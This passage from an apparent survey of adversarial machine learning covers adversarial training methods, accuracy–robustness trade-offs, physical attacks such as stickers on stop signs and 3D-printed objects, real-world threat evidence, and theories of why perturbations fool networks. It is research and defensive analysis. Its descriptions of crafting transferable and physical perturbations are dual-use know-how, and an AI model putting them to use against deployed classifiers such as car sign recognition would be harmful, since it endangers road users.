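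Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and r is an exact maximiser, because the weight gradient at x + r then gives a direction that lowers the maximum itself. Neither condition holds here, since rectifiers have a kink at zero and PGD only approximates the maximum. However, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, which is evidence that the method works anyway.

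The results on CIFAR-10 in 2017 were as follows, for a network that was ten times wider than the standard design.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered this network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points. A network of normal width lost 13.3 points, from 92.7% to 79.4%, and was also less robust. Very small MNIST networks could learn the task from clean digits, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. A simple boundary that separates the training images may still cut through the balls around them. Separating whole balls takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network cannot represent.

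The robust MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. Its first layer learned to threshold the pixels, which suits images that are nearly all black and white but would not work for photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply at perturbation budgets slightly above 0.3, and the thresholds masked the gradients from l_2 attacks. The MNIST figures are therefore a poor guide to how well adversarial training works on other datasets.

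### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

The min-max objective has no setting for the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, obtained one by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly but that are within epsilon of a decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues had a measured natural error of 6.32% and a measured boundary error of 19.97%.

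TRADES, the resulting training method, has a term for each part:

minimise loss(x, y) + β × the maximum of D(x, x + r) over all r in the ball

D measures how far the predicted probabilities for the altered image are from those for the clean image, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k / p′_k). Suppose the network gives "cat", "dog" and "ship" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on a clean picture of a cat, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on the altered one. The first term is 0.41 and the divergence is 0.15, so with β = 6 the second term is 0.92, more than twice the first.

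The attack in the training loop maximises D instead of the ordinary loss. It cannot start at the clean image, where D and its gradient are both zero, so TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
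| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 2 to 5 loses more clean accuracy than it gains in robust accuracy. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the 2017 network under the same attack.

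### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes eight forward and backward passes through the network for each weight update, seven for the attack and one for the weights. Training with FGSM takes two. "Free" adversarial training takes one, because it computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up.

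Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 105 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training set) for the seven-step method, 25 for FGSM and 13 for free training, close to the expected ratio of 8 to 2 to 1. But free training needed many more epochs. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, it took 17.4 minutes, while the seven-step method took 17.5 and FGSM took 6.3. The 2017 code would have taken about 83 hours on the same hardware, so most of the time saved came from other changes, mainly lower-precision arithmetic and a schedule for the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) that allows fewer epochs.

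FGSM training worked only when the attack started from a point other than the original image, and even then it sometimes failed. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% accuracy under PGD attack, slightly less than a random start with the same step size.

| Training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
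| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the published PGD result of 45.8%, but in their own test, PGD training with the same speed-ups produced a model that was 4.6 points more robust.

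The failures in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD on the training images suddenly falls to zero while clean accuracy looks normal. Accuracy under FGSM doesn't reveal the problem; it was 95.1% for the earlier CIFAR-10 network. The remedy is to run PGD on a small training batch from time to time and stop training when accuracy under PGD drops. With this early stopping, the first run in the table kept 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

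A random start may only postpone the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a collapse after about 15,000 batches despite random starts. A network trained without random starts also collapsed several times, but recovered whenever the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches.

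Wong and colleagues suspected that perturbations from a fixed start lack variety, because each value changes by exactly epsilon or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this, after a version of PGD training modified to test it did as well as the ordinary one (50.64% and 50.48%). The paper points instead to the length of the perturbation, since the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. If the start is uniformly random and unrelated to the gradient's sign, a step of epsilon takes half the values to the edge of the ball and leaves the rest between zero and epsilon. The l_2 length is then about 82% of the maximum. A step of 1.25 × epsilon gives about 89%, and a step of 2 × epsilon always gives 100%, which fits the failure at 16/255.

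Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), a later method, N-FGSM, prevents the collapse by leaving out the projection and making the perturbations stronger. Another method, GradAlign, trains the network to have similar input gradients at the clean and altered images. According to the same paper, the mechanism is still not adequately explained.

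### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a failure that develops more slowly. Training for longer than necessary usually does little harm to test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training it can greatly reduce robust accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) tracked this on CIFAR-10. The robust test error fell briefly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose for the rest of the run. With smoother schedules, the error changed more smoothly but still rose, and the best results were worse than with sudden cuts.

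| Failure | Accuracy under PGD, training images | Accuracy under PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic overfitting | Falls suddenly to 0% | Falls suddenly to 0% |
| Robust overfitting | Keeps rising | Peaks soon after the learning rate drops, then declines |

Clean test accuracy can stay stable throughout training, so a designer has to measure robust accuracy on held-out images along the way and keep the best version of the model. Goodfellow and colleagues did something similar in 2014 because the error on clean validation digits was too flat to show when to stop. Early stopping was also essential to the 56.61% reported for TRADES, so it may account for some of the advantage over the 2017 network.

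### A worked model of the accuracy trade-off

Clean accuracy fell in nearly all these experiments. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification task in which no training method could avoid this drop. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean with the same sign as y.

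If there are 100 weak features, each with mean 0.3 × y, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 62% of the time. Their average has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift each weak feature against the label, moving its mean from 0.3 × y to −0.3 × y. The average of the weak features is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 at worst, so it keeps its sign.

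| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with every feature shifted by up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Every way of combining the features has this problem. The strong feature points to the wrong label on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right by following the weak features. An attacker can make an ordinary input look just like one of these by reversing its weak features, and the classifier will then usually follow them to the wrong label. In general, if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × 0.95/0.05 = 19δ. The limit on robust accuracy is therefore 19% at 99% clean accuracy, 76% at 96% and 95% at 95%.

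The theorem assumes that the budget is at least twice the weak features' mean and that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. It also assumes, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, that no classifier of this data is both highly accurate and robust. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution. The theorem shows that an unavoidable trade-off is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether photographs have one.

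The choice of budget matters here too, because the shift it allows makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An ideal observer would usually change its answer as well. Zhang and colleagues give a plainer example, in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates in stripes of width epsilon. The perfect classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures. The attacker can change the correct label within the budget, and the constant classifier has the lower robust error only because that error is measured against the original label.

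People seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, which is the usual evidence that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues support this with their estimate that people correctly classify 96.46% of altered CIFAR-10 images, after invalid ones are removed. Tsipras and colleagues argue, however, that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a network trained to ignore those patterns would lose that advantage.

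*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) argues that extra data can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Its method, robust self-training, uses a standard model to label additional images, then trains a robust model on these and the original images. It can be combined with TRADES, whose second term needs no labels. Recent results on CIFAR-10 favour this view, since the clean accuracy of robust models has risen along with their robustness.

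### More data and diffusion models

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, especially on MNIST. The perturbed images then act as extra data. With more real images, the benefit shrinks, and eventually adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. High robust accuracy, however, seems to require far more images than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

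Diffusion models can supply extra images for adversarial training. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained one without extra real photographs and used its output for adversarial training with TRADES. Bartoldson and colleagues built on this recipe for their 73.71% model.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use the diffusion model's activations. They feed it a slightly noisy copy of each training image and record the activations of a middle layer. While the classifier trains on the adversarial version of the image, a small additional network maps the classifier's activations to the diffusion model's, and an extra loss term rewards similarity between the mapped and recorded activations. The diffusion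 model stays fixed during training, and the classifier doesn't need it afterwards.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Synthetic images | Clean and robust accuracy | With diffusion activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | None | 84.62%, 55.27% | 89.18%, 57.71% |
| Wide residual network, different size | 1 million | 91.12%, 63.35% | 92.32%, 64.09% |
| The same | 20 million | 92.44%, 67.31% | 93.17%, 67.86% |
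| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35%, 71.31% | 95.13%, 72.03% |

Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at 8/255. Synthetic images account for most of the gain, but the rows also differ in training time and, in some cases, in the network. Doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, so longer training alone does little. Using diffusion activations as a training target helped in every row, most of all without synthetic images. In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with an encoder of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy with one million images fell to 62.62%, below the result without any such target. Learning to generate images therefore seems to matter more than exposure to noise.

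The best clean accuracy in the table, 95.13%, almost equals the 95.2% of the standard network from 2017, so most of the 7.9-point loss measured that year was not a fixed property of the dataset. Robust training may still lower clean accuracy, because a modern standard network trained with the same extra images might score higher.

On ImageNet, four million synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of one pretrained convolutional network from 49.40% to 54.34% at 4/255, and diffusion activations raised it further to 56.42%. Both this result and the 72.03% on CIFAR-10 are below the leading RobustBench scores. It is uncertain why synthetic images help so much. Earlier work credited their quality, but Huang and colleagues suggest that they may help more because they are easier to classify than real photographs.

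### Robust models as sources of perturbations

An attacker can also use a robust model as a substitute, making perturbations on it to fool someone else's model. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and obtained a standard version of each. To test transfer, they made perturbations on four small architectures and applied them to eight larger ones, using both the robust and the standard version of every model. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the input. The table gives the target models' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

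| Perturbations made on | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Perturbations from robust models transferred better to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on features that different models are more likely to share, so a perturbation that disrupts those features should affect more models. They base this on maps of the pixels that most influence a prediction. In their example of an ostrich, the robust model relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard model relied on feather texture and background.

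The large attack budget makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers trained the robust models at 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255, eight times as much. White-box PGD already reduced every robust model to below 13% accuracy at 5/255, so the models had little resistance left at 16/255. They also misclassified 28% to 50% of clean images, which lowers the figures in their column. Since perturbations made on robust networks can fool people too, some of the altered images may no longer clearly match their labels.

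Older experiments confirm the effect between robust models at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a network trained with the 2017 method kept 84.39% accuracy on perturbations from a standard model but only 66.00% on those from a TRADES model. The TRADES model kept 87.60% on perturbations from a standard model and 70.14% on those from the network trained with the 2017 method. The advantage against standard targets is smaller in the ImageNet study, at about six points, and still needs testing at small budgets. Tests of a defence with transferred perturbations should therefore include some made on robust models, because perturbations from standard models alone can make the defence look much stronger than it is.

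## Judging the danger to systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far start from an image file and use the target model's gradients. Someone attacking a system in use often has neither. A laboratory perturbation becomes a danger only under four conditions. The attacker must control something that will appear in the system's input. The perturbation must survive whatever happens to the image before classification, such as photography, cropping and compression. It must work on a model whose weights the attacker does not know. Finally, there must be no easier way to get the same result, or the attacker would use that instead.

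Many papers avoid the problem of attacking an unknown model by assuming white-box access. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that if outsiders had the access many attack papers assume, the system would have a larger security problem than adversarial examples.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, an image classifier whose weights they had, and printed them on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen images. Perturbation budgets are in grey levels out of 255, and the "least likely" attack takes many small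 steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack and budget | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Accuracy on photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| FGSM, 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Least likely, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

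At the largest budget, the classifier mislabeled nearly two-thirds of the photographs of FGSM images, but it also mislabeled about a fifth of the unaltered prints, so the perturbation accounts for about 43 percentage points. At a budget of 2, the difference shrinks to 11 points, and each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points because there were so few images.

The iterated attack is far stronger on image files, but it lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it relies on subtle patterns that this process destroys. In another test, they used only images on which the attack had already succeeded in the file with high confidence. This selection helped FGSM, leaving just 5.1% of the photographs correctly classified at a budget of 16. But it weakened the iterated attacks, and the classifier recovered the correct label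 on more of the photographs than it had with random images. The perturbation that works best on a file may therefore fail once the image is printed and photographed.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of 2 to 16 grey levels all failed after printing, including FGSM at the size that had worked in 2016. When the attack accounted for the distortions of printing, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six images are too few to explain the disagreement about FGSM, but the experiment shows that a faint perturbation can still work after printing if the attacker prepares for it. The attacker still needs to know the model and, in effect, the printer and camera.

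### Glasses and a turtle

Attacking a system through a camera is easier if the attacker accepts a visible change. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues printed perturbations on the frames of eyeglasses to fool face-recognition systems. They could change only the part of the image that the frames covered, but by a large amount, whereas Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel slightly. Glasses also give attackers control of the input, since people choose what they wear. However, Kurakin and colleagues mention that holding up a photograph of an authorised user is an easier way to attack such systems.

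In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made two 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They chose at random the wrong label that the classifier should give each object. To design the surface colours, they used expectation over transformation, which also works against randomised defences, and averaged over viewpoints, distances and lighting. They then photographed each object 100 times from varied positions.

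| Object | Classified as the chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had classified the unaltered prints correctly every time. In simulation, 200 altered objects received the chosen label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, although the rate was much lower for some. A change of viewpoint therefore does not always destroy an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues call adversarial examples a practical concern for real-world systems, but the turtle alone does not establish this, because they knew the classifier's weights and made the object themselves. They also report that fooling the classifier from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger perturbation, which makes the alteration more noticeable.

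### Stop signs in front of a classifier

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a less controlled setting than the glasses experiment, where pose, distance and lighting had varied little. They chose road signs, which anyone can reach and which a car sees from a changing distance and angle. Their perturbation was a set of black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers are easy to see but resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

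The stickers made one classifier produce the intended wrong label in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They succeeded against a second classifier in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to them, and the classifiers received images already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign with an object detector that searches the whole scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group showed that these signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector, so detection makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

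### Stop signs in front of commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from brands popular in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs (one car did both), giving five functions to attack. The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and prepared each attack on two publicly available substitute models. They drove past every altered sign three times.

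Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded. The other two succeeded in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. The reported rates also poorly predicted which method would work. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and one of the two successes came from the method of Eykholt and colleagues, whose reported rate was 18.9%.

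Wang and colleagues propose that part of the reason lies outside the neural network. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. If a car stores detected signs in this way, a single correct detection defeats a hiding attack, because the sign stays in memory until the car has passed its location.

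Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.5. An attack that hides the sign must succeed all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs only one success, which has a probability of about 97%. The usual measure, the average success rate over frames or distances, is 50% in both cases.

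Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to detectors whose weights they had, using printed stop signs and typical driving speeds.

| Method for hiding a stop sign | Average success over distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| A method from 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| A method from 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attack in the earlier experiment succeeded in 84.8% of video frames, which seems less alarming if the car has memory, since it needs to read only one of the remaining frames correctly. But memory makes a fake sign more dangerous. When Wang and colleagues transferred the 2019 paper's attacks to unfamiliar models, they estimated a success rate of 64.2% for making a sign appear and 12.4% for hiding one. They did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the low success rate in the road tests applies only to hiding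 signs.

Memory cannot fully explain that low rate either. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own models probably matter too, but the manufacturers do not publish the cars' models.

The road tests have other limits. An attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The cars also drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave them longer to detect each sign than they would have in traffic. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes all the cars sold by five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

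An older paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), is more worrying. It reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to its model. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who also found a car that failed every time. An attacker can't count on a printed sign working against any given car, but someone who can test signs on one car model might find a sign that works reliably. As Gilmer and colleagues observed, anyone who just wants cars to miss a stop sign can also remove it.

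### When the attacker can send a file

When a system accepts image files, an attacker can submit an altered file directly, so the perturbation does not have to survive being printed and photographed. Medical imaging is a plausible example, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) includes it among the security-sensitive uses of computer vision. Suppose an insurer used a classifier to check scans before paying for treatment. A dishonest clinic would control the file and have a financial motive to alter it. The perturbation would still have to work on the insurer's model, and the clinic might find it simpler to submit another patient's scan. A more ordinary problem, which Gupta and Passerone also discuss, is that medical images vary with the patients, the equipment and the imaging procedure, so a model can fail without any attacker.

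Spam, phishing pages and malware also reach their targets as files or messages, and attackers are certainly active here. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) investigated how they work, using data from a security company's deep-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades and no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

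Even a perfect perturbation may not reach its target model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks made in bulk, including repeated queries, and deep learning matters mostly in the last. Because the filter does not respond immediately, a spammer may not learn which message triggered it, or even that a model was involved, and laboratory-style query attacks depend on this information.

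Simple methods also take less effort. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries, but in a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the team that needed the fewest queries, 320, was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. A criminal may well prefer the quicker method, even if it needs nearly twice as many queries.

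For the same reason, Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Researchers usually judge a defence by white-box attacks, which can show whether a network is robust, but a company with a limited budget needs to know which attacks it is likely to face.

### Documented incidents

In 2022 or early 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by a gradient-based attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still states that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new search.

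Interviews and surveys suggest that attacks on machine-learning systems do occur, mostly in cruder forms. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of partly automated fraud in interviews with people who build such systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded from a survey of practitioners that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than other security incidents.

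Failing to find gradient attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen, because a victim could easily mistake a successful small perturbation for an ordinary error. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients. The stronger evidence is that easier methods keep working. A company that runs an image classifier has good reason to worry about unusual inputs and visible tampering before changes of 8/255. That order could change if defenders blocked the easier methods or if ready-made tools made gradient attacks just as easy.

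### Adversarial examples as a small alignment problem

Some researchers care about adversarial examples, whether or not criminals exploit them, because they bear on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions and values. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". The designers of an image classifier want it to recognise a cat wherever a person would, but a high score on ordinary test photographs does not show that it will do so on inputs chosen to make it fail.

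More capable AI systems face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they must behave acceptably over a vast range of possible images and texts, and any test covers only a tiny part of that range. Salvatore and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as a warning that alignment may be even harder than adversarial robustness, which has remained unsolved for more than a decade. Gupta and Passerone report that models that take both images and text are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

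The analogy has weaknesses. Within a small l_p ball, the correct answer is nearly always the original label, whereas people often disagree about what an AI system should do. An image classifier also has no plans or goals that could conflict with those of its designers. A misaligned system might cause harm on ordinary inputs. Progress against small l_p perturbations may not help with other changes to images, such as the small rotations that still fool models trained for l_infinity robustness.

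These objections are strong reasons not to treat high robust accuracy as evidence that a system is safe. They do less to weaken the warning from adversarial examples, because that warning is based on models' failures. The l_p problem is exactly defined and easy to test, yet even the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of the test images. If good behaviour is this hard to secure under such favourable conditions, high scores on ordinary tests are a poor reason for confidence under worse ones. The warning applies widely to other AI systems if the failures come from how networks learn from examples, but much less if they come from something specific to pixels and image classifiers.

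## Working out why small perturbations succeed

Researchers have not agreed on why small perturbations succeed, and the answer affects how widely the warning applies. A good explanation has to account for why a single gradient step often succeeds when random noise of the same size has almost no effect, and why the same perturbation can fool networks trained on different images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", but this does not explain why they transfer between networks.

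### Too linear, or not linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so thousands of tiny input changes aligned with the gradient add up to a large change in the output. Most people at the time blamed extreme nonlinearity. On Goodfellow's account, the nearly linear units that designers choose to make networks easy to train also make them vulnerable.

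If the linear explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions of input space. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten "4" along its FGSM direction and recorded the ten class scores. The scores changed almost linearly with epsilon, the size of the perturbation, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of epsilon, which suggests that the adversarial examples were not confined to a small pocket.

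Different networks should also make the same mistakes, because each would resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. The researchers used a maxout network to create perturbed digits, then gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network also had much lower confidence in its mistakes, averaging 1.2% on the FGSM examples it misclassified. Deeper RBF networks might have been a remedy, but the researchers could not get them to fit the training data.

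These results are consistent with the linear explanation but don't rule out others. Two models trained on the same digits could also agree because they had learned the same patterns.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether networks are as linear as the linear explanation assumes. A network of rectifiers is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every such change along a straight line between two images. They compared the line from an image to its FGSM version with a line from the same image in a random direction. In normally trained networks, the FGSM line typically crossed more linear pieces per unit of length, with a median ratio of 1.36 and the middle half of ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. The gradients along the FGSM line also differed from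 the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They conclude that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the argument only needs the loss to keep rising along one direction, which can happen while the slope changes. If the loss rises at a rate of 10 per unit over the first half of the line and 6 over the second, the line crosses a boundary between pieces, but the loss still rises by 80% of what the first slope predicts. A more direct test would compare the actual rise with the predicted rise, epsilon × ‖g‖₁.

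Many networks are certainly not exactly linear across the whole perturbation ball. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, attacks that took many small steps succeeded far more often than a single FGSM step. Salvatore and colleagues raise the same difficulty.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces. Linearity could still cause adversarial examples, because a linear function is easy to fool only if its slope is large compared with the margin between the classes. A robust network can be nearly linear around an image because it is nearly flat there.

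### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians have proved a weaker form of the linear account for untrained networks. Earlier arguments relied only on geometry. On a high-dimensional sphere, if each of two classes covers a fixed share of the surface, almost every point lies close to the boundary between them. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this geometric argument explains why adversarial examples exist but not why they are easy to find.

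They prove that in a fully connected network with random weights, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with probability approaching one as the number of input values grows. The step's length relative to the input also shrinks towards zero. The two-layer version of the theorem holds for a broad class of activation functions, however quickly the width grows. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, a much weaker condition than the one Sotoudeh and Thakur tested.

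In February 2026 Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random convolutional networks with two classes. A simplified version of the argument rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the given image is no larger in size than some constant a.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
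3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign reverses. Neither constant grows with the size of the image, but the l_2 length of a typical image grows with the square root of its number of values (about 55 for 3,072 values). Larger images therefore need a proportionally smaller change.

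The full theorem shows that a single gradient step succeeds with at least 95% probability. The network must have a fixed number of layers that narrow in a certain way, and its activation function must be smooth. The smoothness condition excludes the ordinary rectifier, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it.

So the standard designs are fragile even before training. The theorems are less informative about networks in use, because training moves the scores away from zero and changes the gradients. Montanari and Wu cite one result for trained two-layer networks, but it holds only if the number of training examples is at most about the square root of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that would be about 55 images instead of 50,000. Random weights also can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two networks with independent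 random weights have unrelated gradients. The cause must be something trained networks share, and the obvious candidate is the data.

### Patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photographs contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can make predict the wrong one. The weak features in the accuracy trade-off model of Tsipras and colleagues are an example. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns these patterns too. An attacker can then alter them without changing what a person sees. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate robust from non-robust features by building new training sets from CIFAR-10.

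For the first set, they wanted images containing only robust features. They recorded each training image's activations in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They then altered an unrelated image by gradient descent until it produced the same activations, and gave it the original image's label. Patterns that the network did not use should be unrelated to the labels in the new set.

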